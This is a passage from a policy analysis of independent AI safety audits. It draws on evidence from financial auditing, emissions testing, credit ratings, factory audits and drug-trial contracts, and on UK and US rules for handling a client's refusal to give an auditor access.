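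This supports the view that who selects the auditor matters in its own right. In Gujarat, the hiring rule changed along with the fee and the back-checks, so its separate effect is unknown. But the result is hard to apply to AI, because investors in a company are an identifiable group with a financial interest in accurate accounts, while the people who rely on an AI audit include users, other companies and members of the public who may never have heard of the auditor. A regulator or an independent fund would have to choose the auditor on their behalf, and it might have interests of its own.

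### When auditors believe their own bias

Auditors in Gujarat who invented pollution readings did so knowingly. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) studied a less deliberate problem, whether people who work for one side can still form an unbiased private opinion when they have a financial incentive to do so.

The first experiment involved 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five short cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether the company's proposed accounts complied with them. Half were told they were the company's external auditor, and half that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved the accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those assigned to the investor.

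Asking the auditors to work out the correct accounting before judging the company's version made no significant difference. This is a little discouraging for AI audits, where it might seem an obvious precaution to form an independent view before reading the developer's analysis.

The cases were hypothetical, and the gap of eight percentage points was modest. But it appeared even though the participants had no real client to please and had unusual reasons to be careful. They had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and they had signed a consent form with "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

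The second experiment used 112 paid volunteers in groups of four. Two played the buyer and seller of a fictional company, and the other two were agents, one advising each side. All four read the same information. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. An agent earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of $14 million, the value given by a panel of accounting and finance professors.

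The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents knew their role had influenced them, but they underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million on average, but those estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The researchers also varied how the agents earned money. Some received a flat fee, some were paid according to the price their client obtained, and others could receive up to $10 of future business if the client chose to give it. The form of payment did not significantly affect the agents' private estimates, but it did affect their open advice. Only 17% of the agents hoping for future business endorsed the client's valuation without changes, compared with about half of the others. Two-thirds of the changes they suggested would have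 pushed the valuation further in the client's favour.

In a third experiment, with another 112 volunteers, every agent received a flat fee. Some agents never met their client, some sat next to their client and exchanged paperwork, and others spent a few minutes getting to know their client first. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents ($16.5 million versus $11.3 million). Agents who never met their clients seemed less biased, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

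These agents were also too confident. More than half bet that their estimate was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, and only a quarter were right. An auditor's sincere assurance that a client has not influenced them may therefore be weak evidence.

Unlike auditors, the volunteers were assigned to help one side. The closest parallel in AI is an outsider who helps a developer improve its safety case and later assesses it. Each experiment also had only 56 agents, split between several conditions, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay or friendship. But the flat-fee agents favoured their clients in private even though they had nothing to gain from it. An evaluator that accepts no money from developers could also favour a developer if it comes to see itself as part of the developer's team.

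This seems to conflict with the results from Gujarat, where new incentives made auditors much more accurate, but the difference may be due to the kind of work. To report accurately, a pollution auditor mostly has to take a sample and record the result. An evaluator deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate has to weigh incomplete evidence, and a bonus for accuracy is hard to design without an agreed answer to compare with. The Gujarat reform also changed whom the auditors worked for, and the first experiment by Moore and colleagues suggests that this can matter even when pay stays the same.

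### How readers interpret a refusal

A published list of what a developer withheld protects the public only if readers treat withholding as a possible sign of trouble, as they do in the models of Grossman and Milgrom.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a simple game. A sender with private information chose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who then had to act on what they knew. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to respond, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough about undisclosed information unless they received repeated feedback.

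Trusting readers can make refusal worthwhile even when other readers are suspicious. Take the earlier example of developers whose safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose half of all readers assume that a developer refusing an audit scores 50, while the other half correctly work out the average score of those that refuse. If developers care about their average reputation among readers, those scoring below t will refuse, where

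t = ½ × 50 + ½ × (t ÷ 2)

The cut-off is about 33, so a third of developers refuse. A developer that scores 5 gets an average reputation of 33, 28 points above its score. If only one reader in ten is trusting, the cut-off falls to about 9. Publishing a list of refusals would not remove the advantage, because every refusal in this example is already public.

Feedback helped receivers in the game, but readers of AI audits get much less of it. They may wait years to find out what a withheld file contained, and often they will never know. Investors, insurers and regulators who read many audits might learn faster than the public, especially if later incidents or court cases reveal the files' contents.

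Marshall (2015) ran a multi-period experiment in which participants traded assets and the auditor's independence and expertise varied. Sellers drastically overvalued both qualities at first and lowered their valuations after feedback. Buyers came closer to the real value of the auditor's certification, so the audience for an audit doesn't always trust it too much. If developers resemble the sellers, they may at first expect an independent audit to earn them more trust than it does, and later become less interested in one.

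An auditor's reputation can also affect whether people react to a warning sign. *Provision of Non-audit Services and Individuals’ Investment Decisions* (2007) describes an experiment in which participants learned how much a company paid its auditor for the audit and for other services. When the fees for other services were larger, participants invested less in companies with a less reputable auditor, but the disclosure had no effect on investment in companies with a reputable one. The participants may have reasoned that a reputable firm had more to lose by giving in to a client. But readers might give a well-known AI evaluator the same benefit of the doubt when it reports that a developer withheld evidence, even though its reputation can't show what the evidence contained.

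In *Auditor rotation and the appearance of independence*, non-professional investors thought auditors were more independent if the company had a strong audit committee, the group of board members who oversee the audit. Changing the whole audit firm every five years, instead of only the partner in charge, made no significant difference to their beliefs. These findings concern how independent auditors appear, so a developer could improve how its audits look by setting up a strong committee without giving the auditor access to any more files.

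VoxEU, a site where economists write about policy, published a column on the findings of Jin and colleagues that urged policymakers to help customers "understand the sound of silence". Auditors could help with this by stating what a refusal kept them from finding out. If a report says only that the company withheld three of 40 files, readers have to work out for themselves why that matters. They would learn more from a sentence such as "We cannot tell whether the monitoring system worked in March, because the company withheld the logs." A developer with the right to redact the report might want to remove that sentence, arguing that it reveals how the monitoring works.

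## What observational studies of other audit markets found

The closest natural experiment on access arose when several governments refused to let an American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspect their audit firms. The PCAOB has to inspect every firm that audits a company registered with the US securities regulator, including firms abroad, and 911 foreign audit firms had registered with it by the end of 2012. China and some European countries kept its inspectors out because of legal conflicts and concerns about sovereignty, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *PCAOB International Inspections*. China let them in only after a US law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges.

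This dispute was about a regulator's access to auditors, not an auditor's access to a client. Auditors in the closed countries presumably saw as much of their clients' books as auditors elsewhere did, so studies of the dispute can't show what an auditor misses when a company withholds files. But they can show how auditors behave when an outsider can check their work. In the leverage condition, such checks raise d, the chance that a suppressed finding comes out.

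### Where inspectors could enter

Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared auditors of US-registered foreign companies in countries that admitted PCAOB inspectors with those in countries that didn't. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may not stay in business, and reported more material weaknesses, which are serious flaws in a client's financial controls. Their clients also did less earnings management, which is using the flexibility in accounting rules to make profits look better. These differences appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

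The comparison would be misleading if auditors in the countries that let inspectors in were already stricter. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before the inspections began, which makes this less likely. Lax auditors also couldn't opt out, because governments decided who was open to inspection. But a government might refuse inspectors for reasons related to the state of its companies, and the countries that allowed inspections may have introduced other reforms at about the same time.

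Going-concern opinions may also be an unreliable measure of audit quality. In *The Validity of Publicly Available Measures of Audit Quality*, Aobdia checked several common measures against the faults that PCAOB inspectors found in individual audits. Most of the measures he discusses pointed in the expected direction, but audits with a going-concern opinion were more likely to contain faults. Aobdia suggests that the opinion may work as a disclaimer, a warning that protects an auditor who has done too little work. A rise in these warnings therefore isn't good evidence of better audits on its own. An AI evaluator could likewise use caveats to protect itself when it has done too little work.

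Lamoreaux studied auditors who could expect an inspection, whether or not one had taken place. Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, examined the added effect of the first inspection. Their sample was companies in 55 countries that had no US listing but used a foreign auditor registered with the PCAOB. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection could explain. The result is encouraging because the PCAOB had no direct authority over these companies. Inspecting some of an auditor's work seems to have improved the rest, much as surprise checks in Gujarat made auditors more accurate at plants outside the reform.

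Better audits can also change how much outsiders trust a company. *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) found that after their auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, companies raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. The effects were larger for companies short of finance and in countries where no regulator inspected auditors. Lenders also seem to have written more loan conditions that relied on the company's accounts.

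According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, Shroff limited the data to 35 countries outside the United States to avoid mixing in the effects of American securities regulation. An earlier version of the study, *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, compares companies outside American regulation whose auditor the PCAOB had inspected with similar companies whose auditor it had not. Shroff compared how much each group changed, which removes the effect of any lasting difference between them.

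That method doesn't rule out every kind of selection. Good auditors are more likely to receive a clean report, and they may also attract companies that are about to expand. But this wouldn't easily explain why the effects were larger where no local regulator inspected auditors, which is where lenders would have learned the most from a clean report. The effect on financing was also stronger in countries with low corruption and a strong rule of law, perhaps because a favourable inspection is less useful to investors who can't enforce their rights.

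The closest equivalent for AI would be an official inspector with the power to read evaluators' working papers. But an embedded evaluator's working papers would contain the developer's secrets, so the developer could use confidentiality terms to keep the inspector out, as governments used secrecy and sovereignty to keep out the PCAOB.

### Garages that compete for drivers

Vehicle emissions tests provide a large body of evidence on what happens when customers choose their inspectors. *An Empirical Examination of Moral Hazard in the Vehicle Inspection Market* (Hubbard, 1998) used records of individual tests in California and found that drivers could generally reward garages for leniency. Inspectors tended to help vehicles pass, even though a garage that also sells repairs could gain from failing a car that deserved to pass.

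In *Consumer Beliefs and Buyer and Seller Behavior in the Vehicle Inspection Market*, a working paper from the same research, Hubbard estimated how much business a garage lost by failing cars. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Over the long run, an independent garage that failed one more car a month could expect to lose 5.6 inspections a month. The loss was smaller for service stations and new-car dealers, which may depend less on inspections for their income.

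These figures give a rough estimate of q × R, the expected cost of reporting a fault. Drivers behaved as if they started out knowing very little about how strict each garage was and learned from two or three test results. In a later article, *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard found that demand also responded to a garage's failure rate across all its customers. A frontier developer has far better information than a driver, because it can read an evaluator's published reports on its rivals before deciding whom to invite.

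Some of the gap in return rates could reflect differences between drivers rather than their reaction to the result. Old, unreliable cars fail more tests, and their owners may also change garages more often to look for a cheap repair. This would make failing a car appear to lose a garage more customers than it does. Some garages may also have low failure rates because they attract owners who look after their cars.

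*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined whether competition makes the problem worse. Using 28 million tests from more than 11,000 facilities, the researchers found that garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. They argue that firms are especially likely to compete by breaking rules when they can't compete freely on price, because leniency is one of the few other things they can offer.

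Areas with many garages may also have newer and cleaner cars, which could explain the higher pass rate. But that wouldn't readily explain why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave when they had other garages to choose from, so this second finding makes the case for influence considerably stronger.

AI evaluators can compete this way without breaking a law. If developers provide access without paying, or if all evaluators charge about the same, evaluators can't win work by lowering their price. They could still become known as easy to work with, perhaps by signing contracts quickly and asking for fewer files. Adding evaluators to the market would then give the public more reports without making the evaluations stricter.

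### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

A change in who paid for bond ratings provides a cleaner test. Moody's switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974 (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011, *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*). In the years between, the two agencies rated many of the same bonds, but issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P.

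Jiang and colleagues used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's.

Comparing Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bond rules out the possibility that S&P merely had better bonds to rate after 1974. Suppose Moody's rated a bond one step higher than S&P did in 1973, and the two gave it the same grade in 1975 because S&P had raised its rating. If the bond had become safer, Moody's should have raised its rating too. The comparison doesn't rule out a change in S&P's methods unrelated to fees. But Jiang and colleagues found that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, meaning those from which it could expect higher fees or those of lower credit quality. A general change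 in methods wouldn't obviously have affected only those bonds.

The harder objection is that a higher rating may be more accurate. S&P could have been too strict when investors paid, and the new fees might have corrected that bias. Evidence on defaults would help to settle this, and *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) provides some from a related setting. Companies with a longer relationship with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar companies. If agencies had kept the safest clients longest, those clients should have defaulted less often, but they didn't. Investors also demanded a discount on these companies' bonds, which suggests that they partly recognized the ratings were too high.

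Mählmann's results support two explanations, both relevant to AI audits. An agency may become reluctant to upset a long-standing client, or the client may learn which information produces a good rating and supply more of it. Companies benefited more from long relationships when they had stronger reasons to manipulate the information they supplied or to pressure the agency. A developer that works with the same evaluator on several models could similarly learn which documents prompt awkward questions. It could do this even while granting more access every year, and an evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would be just as exposed.

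The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the system in which issuers pay for ratings, arguing that it produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. The think tank points out that bonds with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. But this shows only that the agencies put the bonds in roughly the right order. An agency that graded every bond two steps too high would still rank them correctly, but investors who relied on the grades would take on more risk than they intended. Likewise, an AI evaluator deciding whether a model was safe enough to release would need more than a correct ranking of models.

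Changing who pays can also replace one bias with another. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that charges investors, tended to upgrade bonds that offered a higher yield. Some investors, such as insurers, must hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so a generous rating lets them hold a high-yield bond with less capital. If insurers or business customers paid for AI audits, some of them might also want a favourable report, because it would let them sell cover or use the model without further checks.

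### Factory audits

Companies that buy goods from factories abroad often require audits of working conditions, and either the buyer or the factory may pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations of a code of conduct when the supplier paid. They also reported fewer when the audit team had visited the supplier before, had less experience or training, or was all male.

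These findings are harder to interpret than the bond ratings, because no factory had a second audit on the same day. Well-run factories may be more willing to pay for their own audits, since they expect to show the results to several buyers. Auditors would then find fewer violations at the factories that paid. A factory may also have fixed some faults after the team's first visit, which would make the second report better even if the auditor was just as independent.

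The results for training may partly reflect how audit firms assign their teams. A firm may send its best people to the factories it is most worried about, and those teams would then report more violations even if training made no difference. The study is good evidence that reports depend on who does the audit and who pays, but weaker evidence of how much reports would improve if buyers paid for all audits.

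The finding about repeat visits raises a concern about embedded evaluation, which relies on outsiders becoming familiar with a developer. Familiarity helps evaluators know where records are kept and whom to ask about them, but it may also make an odd practice seem normal by the third visit. One precaution would be to replace part of the team, so that at least one person sees the company for the first time.

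### Sponsors' rights over drug trials

Drug companies often pay academic doctors to test their products and reserve a say over what the doctors publish. *Constraints on publication rights in industry-initiated clinical trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2006) compared the companies' rights in the protocols (detailed plans) of 44 trials with what was disclosed about them in the resulting papers. Ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved the trials in 1994 and 1995.

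In 22 of the 44 trials, the sponsor owned the data or had to approve the manuscript. Another 18 protocols contained other constraints, such as allowing the sponsor to demand new analyses if it disagreed with the researchers' results, or to delay the work while it waited for patent protection. In 16 trials the sponsor could see data as they came in, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. Almost none of this appeared in the published papers. *Industry attack on academics* (Gornall, 2009) reports that none mentioned the sponsor's ownership of the data or right to approve the manuscript, and only one disclosed its access to incoming data.

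*Evidence About How Commercial Firms Control the Research They "Sponsor"* (2006), a blog post on the study, notes that the sample included only trials that led to a publication. The researchers therefore couldn't have included any trial that a sponsor had completely suppressed. Their study measured how many sponsors had a veto, but couldn't measure how often they used it.

*Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016) examined the protocols of 647 trials with industry involvement, whether or not the trials had reached a journal. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the trials between 2000 and 2003. Of the 456 protocols that mentioned an agreement on publication, 393 (86%) gave the company the right to disapprove of a manuscript or at least review it.

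The researchers found papers for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read. For 197 of them (74%), the paper didn't mention the agreement. Another 25 papers suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials contained a restriction. Readers therefore have good reason to want to see the contract when an AI evaluator reports that it kept full editorial control. An evaluator may say so sincerely despite a restrictive clause, believing that the clause doesn't matter because the company has never used it.

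Companies can also influence papers in ways that contracts don't show. Of the 37 papers whose authors suggested they had unrestricted publication rights, 14 had at least one author who worked for a company. Such an employee could shape a paper's wording even if the company had no right to approve it. A developer's employee who helps an outside team write up its findings might have similar influence.

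Kasenda and colleagues' figures also allow a rough test of whether restrictions kept trials from being published. About 61% of trials with a documented restriction led to a paper, compared with 72% of those whose protocols said there was none. The gap is consistent with suppression, but chance could easily produce it with only 39 trials in the unrestricted group. Most of those 39 also had an academic sponsor, so they differed from the others in more than their publication terms. Trials with no accessible agreement had the lowest publication rate, at 56%. The researchers didn't ask the doctors whether a company had actually limited what they published, and they say they can't estimate how the restrictions affected papers.

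Companies can also reasonably object to the 86% figure, because it combines a power to block publication with a right to read the draft. In *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors accepted that a sponsor should have a limited period, such as 30 to 60 days, to review a manuscript and file for further patents. American Medical News (2005) reported that, in a survey of university administrators by the health law scholar Michelle Mello, 96% would accept a time-limited review, but 93% said it was impermissible to let a sponsor withhold results. Even so, 60% felt pressure in the market for research funding, including pressure to compromise on contract language.

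*Are investigators' access to trial data and rights to publish restricted* (Paludan-Müller, Ogden and colleagues, 2021) examined 42 trials with industry involvement that Danish committees had approved in 2012 and 2013. The sponsor could review publications in 30 of them. In 14 of those, the researchers could ignore its comments, but in 13 they had to comply. The sponsor could delay publication in 21 of the 42 trials. Patients did not learn of these constraints in any of the trials. If AI contracts are similar, "the company may review the report" could mean anything from a check for confidential information to a power to rewrite the findings.

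The trial researchers also faced access problems. Gøtzsche's team used Danish records because it couldn't get trial protocols in the UK. Kasenda and colleagues chose not to ask sponsors for permission to read protocols, because companies with poor reporting practices might have refused, leaving a sample that made reporting look better than it was. Paludan-Müller and colleagues used freedom of information requests, but had to sign confidentiality agreements and couldn't publish detailed examples.

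The Royal Society of Medicine's *Drug trial protocol redactions by industry sponsors exposed* reports that 17 of the 34 Danish protocols for commercial trials had redactions, compared with two of the 36 for non-commercial trials. Redactions were most widespread in sections where earlier research had found serious problems with published trials, such as those on how researchers defined outcomes and recorded side effects. Commercial sponsors have more trade secrets to protect, which could explain the higher rate, but it is harder to see why the definition of a side effect would be a trade secret. A list of the sections a developer had redacted from an AI audit would let readers look for a similar pattern, even without the redacted text.

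### How much weight each study can bear

The table rates how well each study supports the effect listed beside it. "Strong" means there are few plausible alternative explanations for the result, and "moderate" means there is at least one serious alternative. The ratings don't measure how well the results would apply to AI.

| Market | Point of control | Direction and size of effect | Strength of inference |
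|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of foreign companies (Lamoreaux) | Governments could bar inspectors from audit firms | More reported weaknesses and less earnings management where inspectors could enter | Moderate |
| Company finance (Shroff) | Inspection of the company's auditor | After a clean report, outside capital up by 1.4% of assets and investment up by 0.5% | Moderate |
| California emissions tests (Hubbard) | Drivers choose the garage | Drivers 30% more likely to return after a pass | Moderate |
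| Emissions tests and competition (Bennett and colleagues) | Drivers have more garages to choose from | Higher pass rates with more competitors | Moderate |
| Bond ratings (Jiang and colleagues) | Issuers pay instead of investors | S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's | Strong for higher ratings, moderate for bias |
| Factory audits (Short and colleagues) | Supplier pays instead of buyer | Fewer reported violations | Weak to moderate |
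| Danish drug trials (Gøtzsche and colleagues) | Sponsor owns data or approves the paper | Present in 22 of 44 trials | Strong for the terms, weak for their effect on findings |
| Drug trials in three countries (Kasenda and colleagues) | Sponsor reviews or blocks the paper | 74% of papers didn't mention the agreement | Strong for non-disclosure, weak for suppression |

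## What the rules say when a company refuses access

Financial auditing has well-developed rules for when a company refuses to hand something over. An auditor who can't get a document has to follow a set sequence of steps and may have to tell the public about the refusal, whereas the restrictions on drug trials mostly stayed hidden in contracts.

Suppose a large British manufacturer reports annual sales of £200 million, including £40 million to one customer. Its auditor hears about a side letter that may let the customer return the goods. If it does, much of the £40 million might not count as sales yet. The auditor asks for the letter, and the finance director refuses because it is commercially confidential.

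### The auditor's right to the letter

A company cannot refuse its auditor access on grounds of commercial confidentiality. The *Companies Act 2006, Part 16* (2006), which governs the audit of UK companies, gives auditors the right to see the company's books, accounts and vouchers at any time. They can also require whatever information or explanations they think necessary from the company's officers and employees, its UK subsidiaries and anyone who holds its records. This includes people who held these positions at the relevant time, so the auditor could question a sales manager who negotiated the letter and has since left. Apollo Research has no comparable right to question OpenAI's staff.

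The company could still withhold its lawyers' advice about the letter, because nobody has to disclose legally privileged information. If a foreign subsidiary held the letter, the auditor would have to ask the parent company to obtain it, and the parent would have to take all steps reasonably open to it to do so.

Anyone who knowingly or recklessly misleads the auditor on an important point can go to prison for up to two years. Refusing to answer carries only a fine, capped at £1,000 in England and Wales. The heavier penalty for lying makes some sense, because a lie may mislead the auditor and the public unnoticed, while the auditor knows about a refusal and can report it. The auditor can also ask a court to enforce the right of access, but few would want to take a client to court.

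Auditors who fail to obtain information they believe they need must say so in their report. They commit an offence if they knowingly or recklessly leave the statement out. The explanatory notes to the *Companies Act 2006* (2006) trace these duties to a 1985 act.

UK company law therefore makes a refusal visible, but it does less about documents the auditor never asks for. An auditor who would rather not know about the side letter could decide it isn't necessary and never request it.

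### From refusal to report

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, sets out what the auditor should do next. The steps below come from the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 705 (Revised June 2016)* (2016):

1. The auditor asks management to remove the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people responsible for overseeing the company, usually the board or its audit committee, and looks for other evidence.
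3. If the other evidence is good enough, the audit continues as normal.
4. If it isn't, the auditor considers how badly wrong the accounts could be. If the possible error is material (large enough to matter to readers) but not pervasive, the auditor issues a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts "except for the possible effects" of the missing evidence.
5. If the possible error is both material and pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is practicable and legal. Otherwise, the auditor issues a disclaimer, which states that the auditor can't give an opinion on the accounts.

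The South African audit regulator, IRBA, publishes the international version of the standard. IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* contains the same sequence.

In the example, the auditor could write to ask the customer whether it has a right to return the goods. If the customer credibly confirms that it doesn't, the auditor may no longer need the letter. Management could also forbid the auditor to contact the customer, which the FRC gives as an example of a scope limitation. The auditor would then have to decide whether £40 million of doubtful sales is pervasive. An error confined to one part of the accounts can still be pervasive if it affects a substantial proportion of them, so one auditor might qualify the opinion and another might resign.

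An auditor who wants to keep the client has the most room to avoid a conflict at the third step. The auditor could accept the finance director's written assurance as sufficient evidence, and readers would never learn about the letter. Substitute evidence can fail badly. The auditor of Wirecard, a German payments company, accepted a trustee's documents as proof of cash that did not exist.

The second step can strengthen the auditor's position. The auditor must show the board the wording of any planned qualification, which gives the board a chance to produce the missing evidence. A finance director who is willing to refuse an auditor's request may be reluctant to explain the refusal to the board.

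An auditor who resigns or otherwise leaves a UK company must by law make a statement about the departure, and may have to notify the audit authorities. If the client is a public interest entity, such as a listed company or a bank, the auditor must also tell the relevant regulator about anything that might lead to a qualified opinion or a refusal to give an opinion.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on a company's accounts as a whole can't approve one part of them in the same report under the same accounting rules. The auditor also generally has to leave out other important audit matters, because discussing them might make the accounts seem more credible than they are, although UK law requires exceptions. If AI evaluators followed a similar rule, an evaluator that couldn't assess a developer's overall safety case because incident records were missing wouldn't endorse the developer's security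 in the same report.

### The same refusal at a company listed in the United States

American rules put more emphasis on who imposed the restriction. Under the PCAOB's *AS 3105* (2017), an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit. The auditor must give the reasons in the report and can't rely on a note in the company's accounts to explain them.

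If the auditor qualifies the opinion instead, the wording must refer to what could be wrong with the accounts. The phrase "except for the above-mentioned limitation on the scope of our audit" is unacceptable because readers learn from it only that something was missing from the audit.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, requires listed companies to file audited accounts. Under the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), a disclaimer does not meet this requirement. If the auditor qualifies the opinion because of a scope limitation, SEC staff treat the required audit as not having taken place. They also treat the annual report as late, which can stop the company from using a short form to sell new securities. The staff may grant a waiver, but only in rare cases.

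The manufacturer would therefore lose far more by withholding the letter in New York than in England, where it would risk a £1,000 fine. In New York, it would have to produce the letter, let the auditor get the evidence elsewhere, or find another auditor. The rule there penalizes a refusal without anyone having to prove that the letter contains bad news.

But such a severe penalty can also make an auditor reluctant to trigger it. If a qualified opinion would leave the client without valid accounts, issuing one would probably damage the auditor's relationship with the client, so q in the leverage condition would be high. The auditor might therefore accept weaker substitute evidence than it would if the penalty were milder.

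### Pressure on the auditor

US rules also cover attempts to influence the auditor. SEC Rule 13b2-2 has long forbidden a company's directors and officers to make materially false or misleading statements to its accountants. In 2003 the SEC expanded the rule to implement the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The SEC explains the changes in *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003).

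The rule forbids officers, directors and anyone acting under their direction to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence an auditor. They break it if they knew, or should have known, that their conduct could make the accounts materially misleading if it succeeded. The SEC doesn't have to prove that they intended to mislead investors, and a failed attempt also counts. Its examples of conduct that could break the rule include:

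- offering the auditor a future job or a contract for other services
- threatening to cancel the audit if the auditor objects to the company's accounting
- trying to remove an audit partner who objected
- giving the auditor a misleading legal analysis.

People outside the company can also break the rule. They might include a customer who sends the auditor a false confirmation at an executive's request, a lawyer who presses the auditor to limit the scope of the audit, or even consultants at the auditor's own firm. Some commenters on the draft asked the SEC to add slow delivery of information, unavailable staff and undue time pressure to its examples of improper influence. The SEC replied that each of these could amount to improper influence in some circumstances.

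The rule can apply before the audit begins, so a company may not hire an audit firm on condition that the firm limits its procedures in breach of auditing standards, if this could make the company's accounts misleading. AI developers, by contrast, commonly agree the scope with an evaluator before the work starts. Much of this is unavoidable, because AI evaluation has no generally accepted procedures that would show when a scope is too narrow.

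The SEC accepts that a company may have legitimate reasons to change auditors, so the rule can't remove an auditor's fear of losing the client.

### How Sarbanes-Oxley protects auditors, and who still pays them

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is meant to reduce that fear by taking the choice of auditor away from management. At a listed company, the audit committee hires the auditor, sets its fee and oversees its work. The committee's members may not work for the company in any other role. In the example, the finance director could still argue for a more agreeable auditor but couldn't appoint one.

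In practice, executives may still have some influence. The PCAOB interviewed more than 250 audit committee chairs during 2025. Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year* reports that informal discussions with management still played a meaningful part in how the chairs judged their auditors. A finance director could describe a persistent auditor as slow or poorly organised, and the committee might struggle to tell whether the complaint was fair.

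The act also bars auditors from providing certain services, including bookkeeping, to companies they audit, and the client's audit committee has to approve most other services in advance. In judging independence, the SEC considers whether a service or relationship creates a conflict of interest, makes auditors check their own work, has them act as management or makes them advocates for the client.

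The lead audit partner has to hand over after five years, but the audit firm can stay. A one-year cooling-off rule restricts moves from the audit team to senior financial jobs at the client. These rules limit personal loyalty, but the new partner still works for a firm that wants to keep the client. Some committee chairs told the PCAOB that keeping the same team supports good audits, and auditors do lose some knowledge of the company when the team changes often.

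When a listed company changes its auditor, it has to announce the change within four business days. It must disclose whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and whether the two had recently disagreed about accounting or the scope of the audit. The former auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. A company can still switch to a more lenient auditor, but investors will know about the switch and may learn the reason for it.

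The audit committee negotiates the auditor's fee, but the company still pays it, and losing a large client can still hurt the audit firm or the partner in charge. Sarbanes-Oxley changed who controls the relationship with the auditor but did not adopt the central pool and random assignment that researchers tested in Gujarat.

The last protection is inspection by the PCAOB, which annually inspects firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects smaller firms at least once every three years. It selects audits and reads the working papers, so an auditor who accepted weak evidence in place of the side letter would have to consider whether an inspector might find out. The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, which is closer to the Gujarat model. The fee totals $306 million for 2026, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget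 and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

The PCAOB is still operating, although its role may be shrinking. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362.1 million and then replaced most of its board (Newsfile, *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB*, 2026). The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, supports reassessing the inspection programme (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In August, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate. The PCAOB was still setting standards on 1 October, when *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reported that it had revised its agenda.

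The SEC has also been hiring its own team to investigate breaches of auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) speculates that this team could become the main enforcer against auditor misconduct, though the SEC has not announced this. Unlike the SEC, the PCAOB has to keep its investigations confidential until they end, and the SEC's chief accountant observed that audit firms drag out these cases to delay publicity.

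### How the United States got inspectors into China

The PCAOB couldn't inspect audit firms in China for most of its first two decades. Chinese authorities cited sovereignty and argued that audit papers might contain state secrets. US law required the firms to open their files, but Chinese law prohibited them from doing so without permission.

For years, the refusal had little practical effect. Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York even though no American inspector could check their audits. In the disclosure models, investors should treat a refusal as bad news, but here the refusal came from a government and applied to every Chinese company, so a careful company couldn't prove its quality by inviting inspectors in.

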